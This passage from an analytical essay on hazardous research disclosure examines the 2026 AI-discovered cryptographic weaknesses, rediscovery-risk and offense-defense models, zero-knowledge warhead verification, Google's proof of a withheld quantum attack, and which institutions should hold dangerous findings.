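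Unlike the organizations in Project Glasswing, cryptographers had designed and standardized the remedy, post-quantum algorithms, before anyone announced the weakness. But the cryptographer Bruce Schneier said the NSA's hurry surprised him because these algorithms are relatively new and specialists have analyzed them far less than the older ones (Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Anthropic had said its published papers left it somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind two of the standards over the long run, though it saw no practical danger.

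### The chance that someone else finds the weakness first

Withholding a weakness protects people only if they replace the affected cryptography before someone hostile finds the same thing. A simple formula shows how much the speed of replacement matters. Suppose that outsiders rediscover the weakness at an average rate of λ times a year, and that replacement takes *T* years. The chance that nobody finds it in that time is e^(−λ*T*), where e is about 2.718, so the chance that somebody finds it first is:

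1 − e^(−λ*T*)

If λ is 0.5, outsiders would find the weakness once every two years on average. An organization that finishes in half a year then has about a 22 percent chance of being too late, and one that takes three years has a 78 percent chance. Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed themselves roughly half a year. Finishing in three years would meet Google's earlier target, and finishing in four would meet the federal deadline if agencies use all of 2030.

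| Rediscoveries per year (λ) | Half a year | Three years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12% | 53% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 78% | 86% |
| 1 | 39% | 95% | 98% |

These rates are invented. The formula assumes that the rate is constant, that attempts are independent, that everyone switches at the same moment, and that whoever finds the weakness will use it. A finder might instead report it, or might lack the computing power to exploit it, so the chance of actual harm is lower than the table suggests. The formula also leaves out theft.

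The assumption that λ is constant is the least realistic, because AI models keep improving. If λ started at 0.5 and doubled every year, the chance of rediscovery within half a year would be 26 percent, compared with 22 percent at a constant rate. Within three years it would be more than 99 percent. Organizations that can switch quickly therefore don't need to know much about λ, while slow ones should probably assume that someone will find the weakness before they finish switching.

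A public warning may increase the rate of rediscovery, λ, because rivals learn that there is something to find, and it may reduce the replacement time, *T*, because people hurry. The risk depends only on λ multiplied by *T*, so a warning that doubles λ reduces the risk only if it cuts *T* by more than half. If a warning raises λ from 0.5 to 1, an organization that shortens its switch from three years to one lowers its risk from 78 to 63 percent, but the risk rises to 86 percent for one that shortens it only to two years.

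On these assumptions, Anthropic and OpenAI clearly gain from the warning, because they can do in about six months what would otherwise take several years. Owners of hardware that can't be updated gain much less and may be worse off. A warning can still be right for society as a whole, but it mainly benefits organizations with the money and staff to act on it.

For messages that an adversary has already copied, *T* is how long the messages need to stay secret. If that is ten years and λ is 0.5, the chance of rediscovery in that time is over 99 percent, however quickly the sender switches. Switching protects only future messages, and according to NSA, adversaries are already storing encrypted information.

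Some evidence suggests that λ, the rate of rediscovery, is high. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses within the same few months, and if these were the same weaknesses, rediscovery took very little time. But the two companies have similar models and similar reasons for testing them, so their experience may be a poor guide to how quickly a foreign laboratory or a criminal group would rediscover a weakness. The companies have withheld the exact dates, which would help outsiders estimate λ. Withholding them protects some information about how fast the models work, but makes it harder for a hospital or a bank to judge how quickly it should act.

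### The costs of a partial warning

The first days after the warning were confused. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on December 2 that his company had received a briefing, that it was "a big deal" and that he could not give all the details (Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). According to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, he then fell back on advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which were not very clear either. By the next morning, other specialists were telling businesses there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too recommended switching soon (Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

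Soghoian understood that the people who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. Most of the public discussion therefore came from people who did not know the details, some of whom published guesses about which algorithms were weak. These guesses would reveal part of the secret if they were correct, and could lead defenders to replace the wrong systems first if they were not. Similarly, many people had thought Fouchier's bird flu virus was deadlier than it was because few specialists had read his paper.

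Because bitcoin depends on cryptography, its price fell sharply. Wheatley reported that it lost more than 20 percent and that Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, lost 15 percent. He dated the fall to a disclosure on Friday, December 4, but Reuters linked it to the announcement on Wednesday, and neither the agencies nor the companies made their announcements on a Friday. Part of the fall may have been a sensible response to a real risk, but investors could not tell, because nobody had told them whether the cryptography they depended on was affected. People who sold in fear of a weakness that turns out not to affect them will have lost money because of the secrecy.

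Soghoian worries more about a rushed replacement. He compares it to the work that prevented computer failures at the start of 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Hurried changes can shut down important networks, and a hospital or airport that loses its systems for a day is harmed even if no attacker ever appears. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official whom Soghoian cites, thought people were reading too much into the advice and described the switch as a strategic priority, not an emergency.

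More detail might have reduced these harms. Anthropic's published papers appeared the same week and also looked alarming. Within days, outside cryptographers had read them and judged them interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Only a small circle could assess the private findings. Those findings may be far more dangerous, so the comparison doesn't show that the companies should have published everything. But the government could have said on December 2, instead of December 5, that the post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the published papers were unrelated to the private findings. This would have revealed little and prevented three days of confusion about whether the recommended replacement was safe.

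### Should the research itself stop?

The main argument for restricting the research is that someone might steal it. VandeHei writes that American intelligence officials feared China could take the companies' work and use it to get closer to breaking encryption. A thief wouldn't have to repeat the search, and a stolen method may be more useful than any single weakness because the thief could use it to find others. If companies keep searching while most of the world still uses the older cryptography, there will be more to steal, and they may find weaknesses faster than anyone can replace the affected systems.

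A separate reason to restrict customers is that millions of people can use a commercial model, and without safeguards one of them might repeat the discovery with the same kind of tool the companies used. Anthropic and OpenAI are already adding safeguards, but these could hinder honest researchers who test cryptography for a living, so the companies will have to decide whom to exempt.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure of weaknesses in systems people use, especially when defenders need time, but she objects to slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people can trust an algorithm only because many capable researchers have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories.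 She cofounded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses, but cryptographers have long made the same argument about scrutiny.

Her argument about trust is particularly strong now because the government wants the whole country to adopt post-quantum algorithms that specialists have studied for a relatively short time. If AI companies stop looking for weaknesses in cryptography, they also stop testing these replacements. A serious flaw in the new standards would do much less harm if it were found in 2027 than in 2031, after everyone has switched. A pause that covered only attacks on the older algorithms would avoid most of this problem, but a method that works on one kind of mathematics may also be useful for another. It is unclear from the reports whether the requested pause distinguished between the older and newer algorithms.

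The companies cited Goldwasser in their joint statement, writing that slower research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their decision to withhold methods fits her position, but she argued against stopping the research, which they reportedly also did.

Soghoian's main objection is that the United States can't keep such knowledge to itself. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters, as Wheatley reports. Some experts estimate that the best Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters story, puts Anthropic's pause at nearly two months, which is most of that lead. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers AI models in general, and a laboratory with a capable model may not be using it to study cryptography. Still, a pause that binds only American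 companies becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts.

Security clearances would also be a difficulty, because AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who might lose access to secret work, including their own discoveries. 杨 notes that a company would have to seek exemptions or give the work to American staff. The Nth Country physicists also worked under rules that made their own notebooks secret, but the government had hired them for a weapons laboratory and cleared them before they started. Governments have rarely applied such rules to theoretical science in private companies. In the 1980s, the NSA reviewed some academic cryptography papers before publication, but the arrangement was voluntary. In the 1990s, the US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs and eventually failed.

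The case for restricting access to the existing findings is much stronger than the case for stopping the search for more. Sharing the methods with only a few people makes them harder to steal and hinders defenders little, as long as defenders know what to replace. A short pause in the search could also be reasonable while a company improves its security, but a long one would leave the existing findings just as open to theft, would not slow foreign laboratories, and would delay the discovery of any flaw in the new standards.

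NSA's two roles complicate the proposal to give it a first look. It protects American communications, which gives it a reason to want weaknesses repaired, but it also reads foreign communications and may want the weaknesses left alone. Soghoian complained to Reuters that outsiders can't tell whether "the sword or the shield" is making the agency's decisions. In 2014, Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, and had exploited it. The agency denied this, and outsiders could not establish who was right.

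Soghoian also raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses that the companies found in 2026. He offers no evidence that it did, and says only people with access to classified information could tell. If it did know, an earlier warning would have allowed a slower and cheaper switch. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks this process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

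In this case, the NSA did warn the public, and according to VandeHei it did so sooner than the companies expected. Soghoian himself calls the agency the most useful source of technical information during the first days. But at least two companies already knew about the discoveries, and others might soon make them, so the agency had little to gain by staying silent. An agency that saw every new finding first would sometimes be the only body outside the company that knew of a weakness, and it would then be much more tempted to keep the weakness secret.

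## Whether the offense-defense balance can be learned without a blueprint

The cases in this table range from a complete bomb design to an argument about bacteria that nobody has made.

| Case | Question | Most detailed knowledge created | Published | What the public learned | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | Could a few physicists design a bomb from open sources? | A complete bomb design | The result and, decades later, parts of a summary | Secrecy about design was a weak barrier to a state with good physicists | No |
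| Project Bacchus | Could outsiders buy and run a germ plant unnoticed? | A plant that made harmless substitutes | Press reports and officials' comments | The equipment was affordable and on sale | No |
| H5N1 influenza | Could bird flu become contagious among mammals? | Altered viruses and the methods for making them | Both papers, after a delay | It could, in laboratory mammals | Yes, once the papers were out |
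| Botulinum toxin H | Was this a new toxin with no treatment? | The toxin's genetic sequence | Two papers without the sequence | For about two years, that no antitoxin worked, which was wrong | Only after the team shared the bacteria |
| AI uplift trials | How much does AI help a would-be attacker? | Participants' attack plans, in some trials | Mostly average scores | AI can help with planning, but its effect on laboratory work is uncertain | Partly |
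| Nuclear classifier | Can a filter recognize dangerous questions about nuclear weapons? | Claude's answers to weapons experts | The filter's accuracy in tests | How well the filter works, but not what Claude knows | No |
| Paraphrase Project | Could redesigned toxins get past DNA screening? | Thousands of redesigned sequences, none of them made | Detection rates, with sensitive material for vetted applicants | Some software missed many of them, and updates caught most | Mostly |
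| Urbina demonstration | Could a model for finding medicines propose poisons? | A list of suspected poisons, none of them made | The general result | It could, though nobody knows whether the new ones would work | Partly |
| Mirror bacteria | Could they cause a catastrophe? | A detailed analysis, but no organism | A 299-page report | They plausibly could | The reasoning, but not the outcome |
| Cryptography in 2026 | Can unreleased AI models find weaknesses in cryptography? | The weaknesses and the methods for finding them | That weaknesses exist, and which standards they don't affect | What to switch to, but not what is weak | No |

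The scientists who studied mirror bacteria reached the most alarming conclusion in the table without making anything dangerous. They relied mostly on what immunologists and ecologists already knew, so other scientists could look for mistakes. The Nth Country physicists produced a complete bomb design, but the public learned only that one barrier to building a bomb was low, and still has to take the laboratory's word for it. How much the public learned depended more on whether other scientists could examine the evidence than on how close the researchers came to a weapon.

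Most of these studies tested whether an attack was possible. The offense-defense balance also depends on how difficult and expensive it is to stop the attack, which few of them measured. The Paraphrase Project came closest, because it tested screening software before and after it was patched. An attack can be possible in a field that favors defenders, for example when programmers can fix a software flaw before anyone exploits it.

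### Finding an attack and ruling one out

It may take more attack research to show that a technology doesn't allow a catastrophe than to show that it does. One working attack proves a catastrophe is possible, but to prove the opposite, researchers have to rule out every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of.

Suppose that *p* is the chance that a catastrophic attack exists, and *s* is the chance that a search would find it if it does. The search then has a chance of *ps* of ending with an attack in hand. If the search finds nothing, the chance that an attack exists anyway is:

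*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

If *p* is 50 percent at the start, searches of different strengths give these results:

| Strength of the search (*s*) | Chance that it finds an attack | Chance that an attack exists if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 1% |

A government that wanted to lower its estimate of *p*, the probability that an attack is possible, from 50 percent to 1 percent would need a nearly perfect search. Almost half the time, that search would find the attack the government hoped to rule out. Searching is much safer when *p* is already low. If *p* is 1 percent, a search with a 50 percent chance of finding an attack if one is possible will find one only once in 200 times.

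Nobody knows *s* for a real search, because that would require knowing how hard the undiscovered attacks are to find. Cryptographers had trusted the widely used older algorithms because decades of searching had not broken them, but those searches had been weaker than they seemed. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses their researchers had just found "have always existed".

The asymmetry between alarm and reassurance has two important exceptions. One is that an attack designed on paper may not work. Nobody exploded the Nth Country bomb or made the redesigned toxins, so those studies left some doubt about whether the designs would work. In biology, removing that doubt can mean making the dangerous agent, so proving a danger conclusively may be more hazardous than obtaining partial reassurance.

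The other exception is a general argument that covers every possible attack at once. Any fission bomb needs fissile material, so a government can conclude, without examining any designs, that a group with no such material cannot build one. Cryptographers have an even stronger argument for the one-time pad, a cipher that encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message. They have proved that no attack can read the message if the key stays secret and nobody uses it twice. Such long keys are impractical for most purposes, and there is no equally complete proof for everyday cryptography. For much of it, cryptographers can prove that breaking the system would require solving a certain mathematical problem, but they can't prove that the problem is hard.

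A general argument can rule out a danger without anyone designing the attack, but only if the argument has no exceptions. The argument that all mirror bacteria would starve has one, because some nutrients have no handedness and mirror bacteria might be able to live on them.

Even so, researchers should look for general arguments before they look for attacks. An attacker mostly learns from such an argument what he can't do. He can also learn what he needs, as with fissile material, but defenders learn this too, and they may be able to guard what he needs.

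### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

Garfinkel and Dafoe used abstracted research to ask how the balance changes as both sides invest more. In their model of cyberattacks, a system has *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The defender repairs every flaw he finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. The chance that the defender missed any particular flaw is (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the number of flaws the attacker can expect to use is:

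*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with ten flaws. If both sides invest equally, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides invest more in finding flaws, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of them, and after that the defender benefits. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the attacker finds more that the defender has missed. Later the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker to exploit.

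The ratio of the defender's investment to the attacker's follows the same pattern. If the defender finds five flaws, the attacker has to find only two to expect one he can use, so the ratio is 2.5. If the defender finds nine, the attacker has to find all ten, and the ratio falls to 0.9.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A wall along a whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around the half wall. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, a string of forts that France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

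The pattern appears if the defender can stop an attack on any route he fully covers and can eventually afford to cover every route. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the second condition, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would get in one another's way. If the attacker fires *A* missiles, the defender fires *D* interceptors, and each interceptor has a chance *P* of destroying its target, the expected number of missiles that get through is:

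*A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

If an attacker fires ten missiles and the defender fires one interceptor at each, with a 90 percent chance of success, one missile gets through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, ten get through. In this model, more investment by both sides always helps the attacker, and if the missiles are nuclear, even one failed interception could destroy a city.

The model therefore reduces a hard question about a technology to whether defenders can cover every route. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later research, but their conditions suggest where to start. Defenders who need a separate vaccine for each pathogen may never cover all the possibilities, but cleaner indoor air could reduce the spread of many airborne germs at once, including unknown ones. Researchers can use harmless particles to study how much protection it gives, without designing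 a pathogen.

#### Locating a real technology on the curve

The model gives the shape of the curve, but a government also needs to know where on the curve its own systems are. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers seldom find the same flaws as defenders, and that finding more flaws therefore does defenders little good. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the best study of how often the two sides find the same flaws supports him, though it isn't conclusive. In their model, Rescorla's conclusion holds at low levels of investment but not at high ones. To know which case applies to a particular system, someone has to estimate *N*.

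Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake with a method that would also work here. Suppose two teams search the same software independently. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 30 percent, so its 30 flaws are probably about 30 percent of the total. *N*, the total number of flaws, is therefore about 100. The teams could publish these numbers without describing any flaw, but they would have to protect both lists until programmers had repaired everything on them.

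This estimate depends on the teams searching in different ways. If both use similar AI models, they may find many of the same flaws. With 24 flaws in common instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 50, and the software would look safer than it is. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may find more of the same flaws than people do. They think this would help defenders, because an attacker's tool would find flaws the defender had already repaired. But it would help only against attackers with similar tools. An attacker with a different tool might find flaws that neither team had noticed.

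Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until it has found everything. They tested several changes to their assumptions, including diminishing returns, and the basic pattern held. They expect defenders to have a decisive advantage in the long run if their tools can find most of a system's flaws faster than programmers add new ones. AI models now write a lot of code as well as search it for flaws, so both rates are rising. A company could measure both without publishing any flaws.

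### What past attacks can show

Records of past attacks are the safest evidence about the balance, because collecting them creates no new attack knowledge. They also look reassuring, since neither hackers nor terrorists have brought down a civilization, even though computing power has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s and reading a genome has become far cheaper too.

No known biological attack has killed a million people in the roughly 80 years since 1945, but this record puts only a loose limit on the risk. If an event has not happened in *n* years, its true yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The yearly chance of such an attack could therefore be almost 4 percent, or nearly one in three over a decade. The true chance is probably much lower, but the record alone is not enough to show that.

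The calculation also assumes that the danger stayed the same for 80 years. A new technology breaks that assumption, because the years before it existed are no evidence about how people will use it. The data Hanson wanted on small groups doing more damage might therefore appear only after the first disaster.

People's precautions also hide changes in the balance. A bank that can't protect its accounts online will keep them offline, so losses stay low even though attackers have the advantage. Good encryption allowed banks to move online, which gave thieves more to steal and may have left total losses much the same. The worst catastrophes pose a more basic problem because nobody would be left to record them.

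Attack records are better evidence about ordinary crime, where there are many cases and attackers change their methods gradually. They can also show how often people try to cause mass harm, which a laboratory can't measure. For a new kind of weapon, they are mainly useful for checking forecasts that imply disasters should already have happened.

### Recent analyses of AI and cyber conflict

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose whom to strike and when, while defenders design their own networks and can monitor them. Lohn added 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict and considered how better AI would affect each. He identified 44 expected effects and concluded that cyber conflict has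 too many aspects for a single answer.

People may use "offense-defense balance" to mean how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or how easily a weak country can threaten a strong one. The balance is also hard to measure. Lohn notes that estimates of what a cyberattack costs differ by a factor of a million, so Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio could favor either side depending on which estimates are used.

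Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, looked at AI more broadly. They identified six factors that affect whether an AI system does more to endanger society or to protect it:

- its raw capabilities
- who can use it
- how easily people can modify it
- how its developer releases it
- its safeguards
- the society around it.

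They think attackers often have an advantage because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. But they call the overall balance unclear and note that the same system could favor attackers in one use and defenders in another.

Neither analysis required anyone to work out an attack, and most of the factors Corsi and colleagues list are ones that companies and governments can change. A government could ask how widely a model should be available, or how quickly hospitals install software updates, without knowing which attack would come first. But listing the factors doesn't show which have large effects. Researchers could measure some of them safely, including the speed of repairs and how often two AI tools find the same flaws. How well a new model can attack a particular system is harder to measure without having it attack something.

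### Verifying a warhead without revealing its design

Arms control inspectors face the narrower problem of confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning how it works. Past treaties between the United States and Russia largely avoided this problem by having inspectors count missiles, submarines and bombers. A future treaty might limit the warheads themselves, including those in storage. A country could then cheat by handing over fakes for destruction and keeping the real ones.

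Engineers first tried to solve this with an information barrier, a device that measures the object, hides the measurements and shows only a green or red light. The inspector has to trust that the inspected country (the host) hasn't rigged the device, and the host has to trust that the device won't leak its secrets.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a different solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014). It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers including Shafi Goldwasser invented in the 1980s. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their earlier paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explained the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him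 the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the buckets match in all nine, he can be fairly sure that they match in the tenth.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets. If the totals are equal, so were the bags.

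Bob never learns how many marbles the last two buckets started with, so he can infer almost nothing about the bags from the totals. If Alice had prepared one dishonest pair, she would have escaped detection only if Bob left that pair for last, a one-in-ten chance.

The warhead version compares images instead of marbles. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) describes it with photographic film. The host secretly prepares two films, each carrying a negative image of a warhead, and seals them in envelopes. The inspector decides at random which film goes with which object. The host then shines radiation through each object onto its film, which adds a positive image to the negative. If the two images match, they cancel out and leave a flat gray picture that reveals nothing about the design.

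A host with one real warhead and one fake could try to cheat by preparing a matching negative for each, but the inspector would have to pair them correctly by chance, which happens half the time. The chance of escaping detection for ten rounds is about one in 1,000. If the host presents a reference warhead and 25 other objects, one of them fake, the inspector has a 96 percent chance of catching the fake in a single round. Cheating also risks exposing the host's secrets, because a mismatch leaves part of an image on the film.

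Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on aluminum and steel cubes instead of a warhead. They used detectors that record neutrons as bubbles, because electronic detectors are easier to rig. An arrangement identical to the reference gave a flat result. The test clearly exposed three altered arrangements, but a fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminum, was borderline and would have needed more rounds. According to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, researchers had not fully worked out an ideal protocol by 2023.

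#### The need for a known template

The inspector learns only that the objects match a reference warhead, known as the template. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), a panel from two American weapons laboratories examined the proposal and found no way around this limit. If the template were an empty container, every other empty container would pass. The inventors suggested taking the template from a missile already in service, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. The panel accepted that this might add confidence, but the inspector would then rely on where the template came from as well as on the proof.

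This method can't discover unknown attacks or rule them out, because they have no template. Related cryptographic methods, however, let two parties learn whether their secrets match without revealing them, provided that both have written them in the same form. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have not said whether they found the same weaknesses in cryptography. If they compared their findings this way and published only the answer, outsiders would learn something about how likely independent rediscovery is, though also a little about how many weaknesses there are to find.

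### Google's proof of a hidden attack

A zero-knowledge proof can also show that someone has found an attack without revealing it. Google used one in March 2026, after its researchers found that a future quantum computer could break a common type of cryptography, used by bitcoin among others, with about one twentieth of the hardware that earlier estimates required. No existing quantum computer is large enough to do this. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explained that Google had consulted the US government, withheld the design of the attack, and published a proof that the design exists and needs no more hardware than Google said.

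Anyone could check Google's proof, whereas a warhead inspection convinces only those who took part. Marleau and colleagues point out that a record of the inspection would not persuade a third country, because the host and the inspector could have staged it. Google's proof seemed to let the public trust the result without seeing a blueprint.

In April the security company Trail of Bits exploited mistakes in Google's checking software to forge a proof that seemed to beat Google's results (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google repaired the software, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But until then, people who accepted Google's proof had been trusting the software as well as the mathematics.

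The more serious problem was independent rediscovery. About two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published a design that needed roughly the same hardware as Google's and somewhat fewer operations. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, reports that the main technique was already in one of the Google team's earlier papers. The case is therefore weak evidence of how long a truly new idea would stay secret, but many discoveries in a mature field depend on earlier papers.

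Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the withheld method, originally wanted to publish it. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) wrote that defenders need to know what resources attacks require to make informed decisions. According to Ivezic, Gidney concluded that the secrecy had attracted attention, shown other researchers that the problem was solvable, and revealed whom to pressure for the answer. He now thinks the team should have published openly.

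His conclusion is sensible for this attack, because nobody can use it yet and defenders already have a replacement. It would be much less sensible for an attack that works on today's computers. Publishing openly would have removed both the mystery and the two-month delay, and two months can matter a great deal to someone already under attack.

Google's method is also of limited use for reassurance. Mathematicians can in principle turn any proof into a zero-knowledge proof, including one that no attack exists, but they have to find the proof first, and then they have little reason to hide it. The method also reveals what an attack targets, though it hides how the attack works. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI refused to name the algorithms, so they could not have published a proof like Google's without revealing part of their secret.

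### Whether a bare verdict would be enough

Even if researchers could safely establish whether a technology favors attackers, publishing only "yes" or "no" would not be enough for a government to know what to do. The answer would be "yes" both for a weapon that any individual can make and for one that rewards a state for striking first, but the remedies in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis are very different for the two.

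The size of the advantage matters too. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with little military spending. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be short and less destructive. The states do worst when the balance is between these extremes, because they must spend heavily to prevent attacks and the wars that still happen are large. A government that only partly reduced a large offensive advantage could therefore leave both states worse off. The model is a poor guide to weapons that could destroy a civilization, because even a short war with them would be very destructive. It also doesn't apply to terrorists.

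A useful verdict would give the type of attacker, the rough cost of an attack, how soon it might be possible, and whether a general defense exists. None of this amounts to a blueprint. The December warning about cryptography left out most of these details but named a remedy, switching to post-quantum cryptography. Organizations were going to switch anyway, so if the warning proves exaggerated, their main loss will be the extra cost of hurrying.

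Surveillance of everyone who might build a weapon would be expensive, hard to reverse and open to abuse, so a government should not impose it on the basis of a verdict that only a few officials can check. The mirror bacteria group published hundreds of pages to persuade scientists to abandon a line of research. A government that wanted everyone to accept close monitoring would need at least as much public evidence, and some of that evidence might be hazardous to publish. Abstracted research is therefore most useful for choosing measures that would be worth taking even if the verdict were wrong.

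### When the verdict itself is hazardous

A blueprint helps people who couldn't have found the attack themselves, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in the "Goldilocks zone". Confirmation that an attack exists, without the details, mostly helps people who could find it but haven't looked. Suppose a search would cost a criminal group $1 million and the attack would be worth $5 million to it. If the group thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an attack exists, the search is worth at most $500,000 to it on average, so it won't search. Once a government confirms that the attack exists, the search may be worth almost $5 million. If the group had already put the chance at 90 percent, it would have searched without the confirmation.

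A finding that an attack is possible is most hazardous when it is surprising, which is also when defenders most need it. Other governments learned little from the success of the Nth Country Experiment, but Google's announcement gave specialists a precise result to try to match.

A verdict can also do harm without helping any attacker. Babbush and Neven argued that unsupported claims about breaking cryptocurrency could be a kind of attack, because cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe how a week of conflicting warnings about encryption unsettled markets that December. A proof that outsiders could check might have prevented some of the confusion, although it would have revealed more.

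Reassuring verdicts also carry risks. Defenders may relax after hearing that no attack exists, even if the search was weak. And if a government publishes only reassuring verdicts, people will soon understand what it means when it withholds one. If it declares nine technologies safe and refuses to discuss a tenth, an attacker knows to study the tenth.

Researchers could avoid publishing a blueprint by releasing only a total, such as how many of 20 technologies seem to favor attackers. The total could show whether the danger is common enough to justify new institutions without identifying any particular technology. But defenders couldn't learn from it which technology to protect, so someone would have to tell them privately.

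## Who should hold the results

Anyone who warns defenders privately has to keep the dangerous details somewhere and decide who else may see them. The discoverers have usually done both themselves. Livermore kept its bomb design, California's health department kept its toxin sequence, and Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their cryptographic methods. The Paraphrase Project gave its data to a nonprofit trustee instead.

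### Six possible holders

A good holder understands the result, can protect it from theft, and can get defenses built. It also has little to gain from either secrecy or publicity, is accountable for its decisions, and is trusted by people in other countries. The table gives the typical strengths and weaknesses of six kinds of holder, though individual organizations vary.

| Holder | Expertise | Security against theft | Power to get defenses built | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Trust across borders |
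|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' institution | High on the result, lower on attackers | Usually modest | Low | Gains from publications and grants | To funders and its own leaders | Moderate |
| Company | High on its own products | Varies, and thieves have much to gain | High for products it controls | Profit and competition | To owners, courts and regulators | Low among rivals |
| Journal | Can call on many reviewers | Low | Low | Gains from important papers | To its publisher and readers | Fairly high |
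| National security agency | High, with secret knowledge of adversaries | Highest | High at home | May want to use the weakness itself | Mostly secret | Low outside its allies |
| Independent trustee | Depends on whom it can hire | Depends on its budget | Low | Ties to funders and founders | To its board | Potentially high |
| International body | Borrowed from its members | Only as good as its weakest member's | Low to moderate | Members' national interests | To member governments | Highest |

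A national security agency can best protect a result and knows the most about likely attackers, but the discoverers can't easily take the result back. RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, encountered this problem when it wrote rules for its own hazardous findings. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) reports one expert's warning that once the government has information, it is very difficult to control who sees it, even when officials are supposed to share it only with people who need it.

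An independent trustee avoids some of the agency's conflicts but has less money for security. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sees confidential data from AI companies. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterward (METR, 2026). A trustee that held attack methods from several companies would be a more valuable target than METR is now.

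Companies can act quickly when the weakness is in their own product. They also decide much of what the public learns about AI and biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes sorting test results into tiers, with some made public, some shared only with trusted networks of experts, and some kept inside the company. A company would share a result more widely only if it was highly confident that doing so wouldn't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. This protects details well, but it also gives a company a respectable reason to withhold an embarrassing result.

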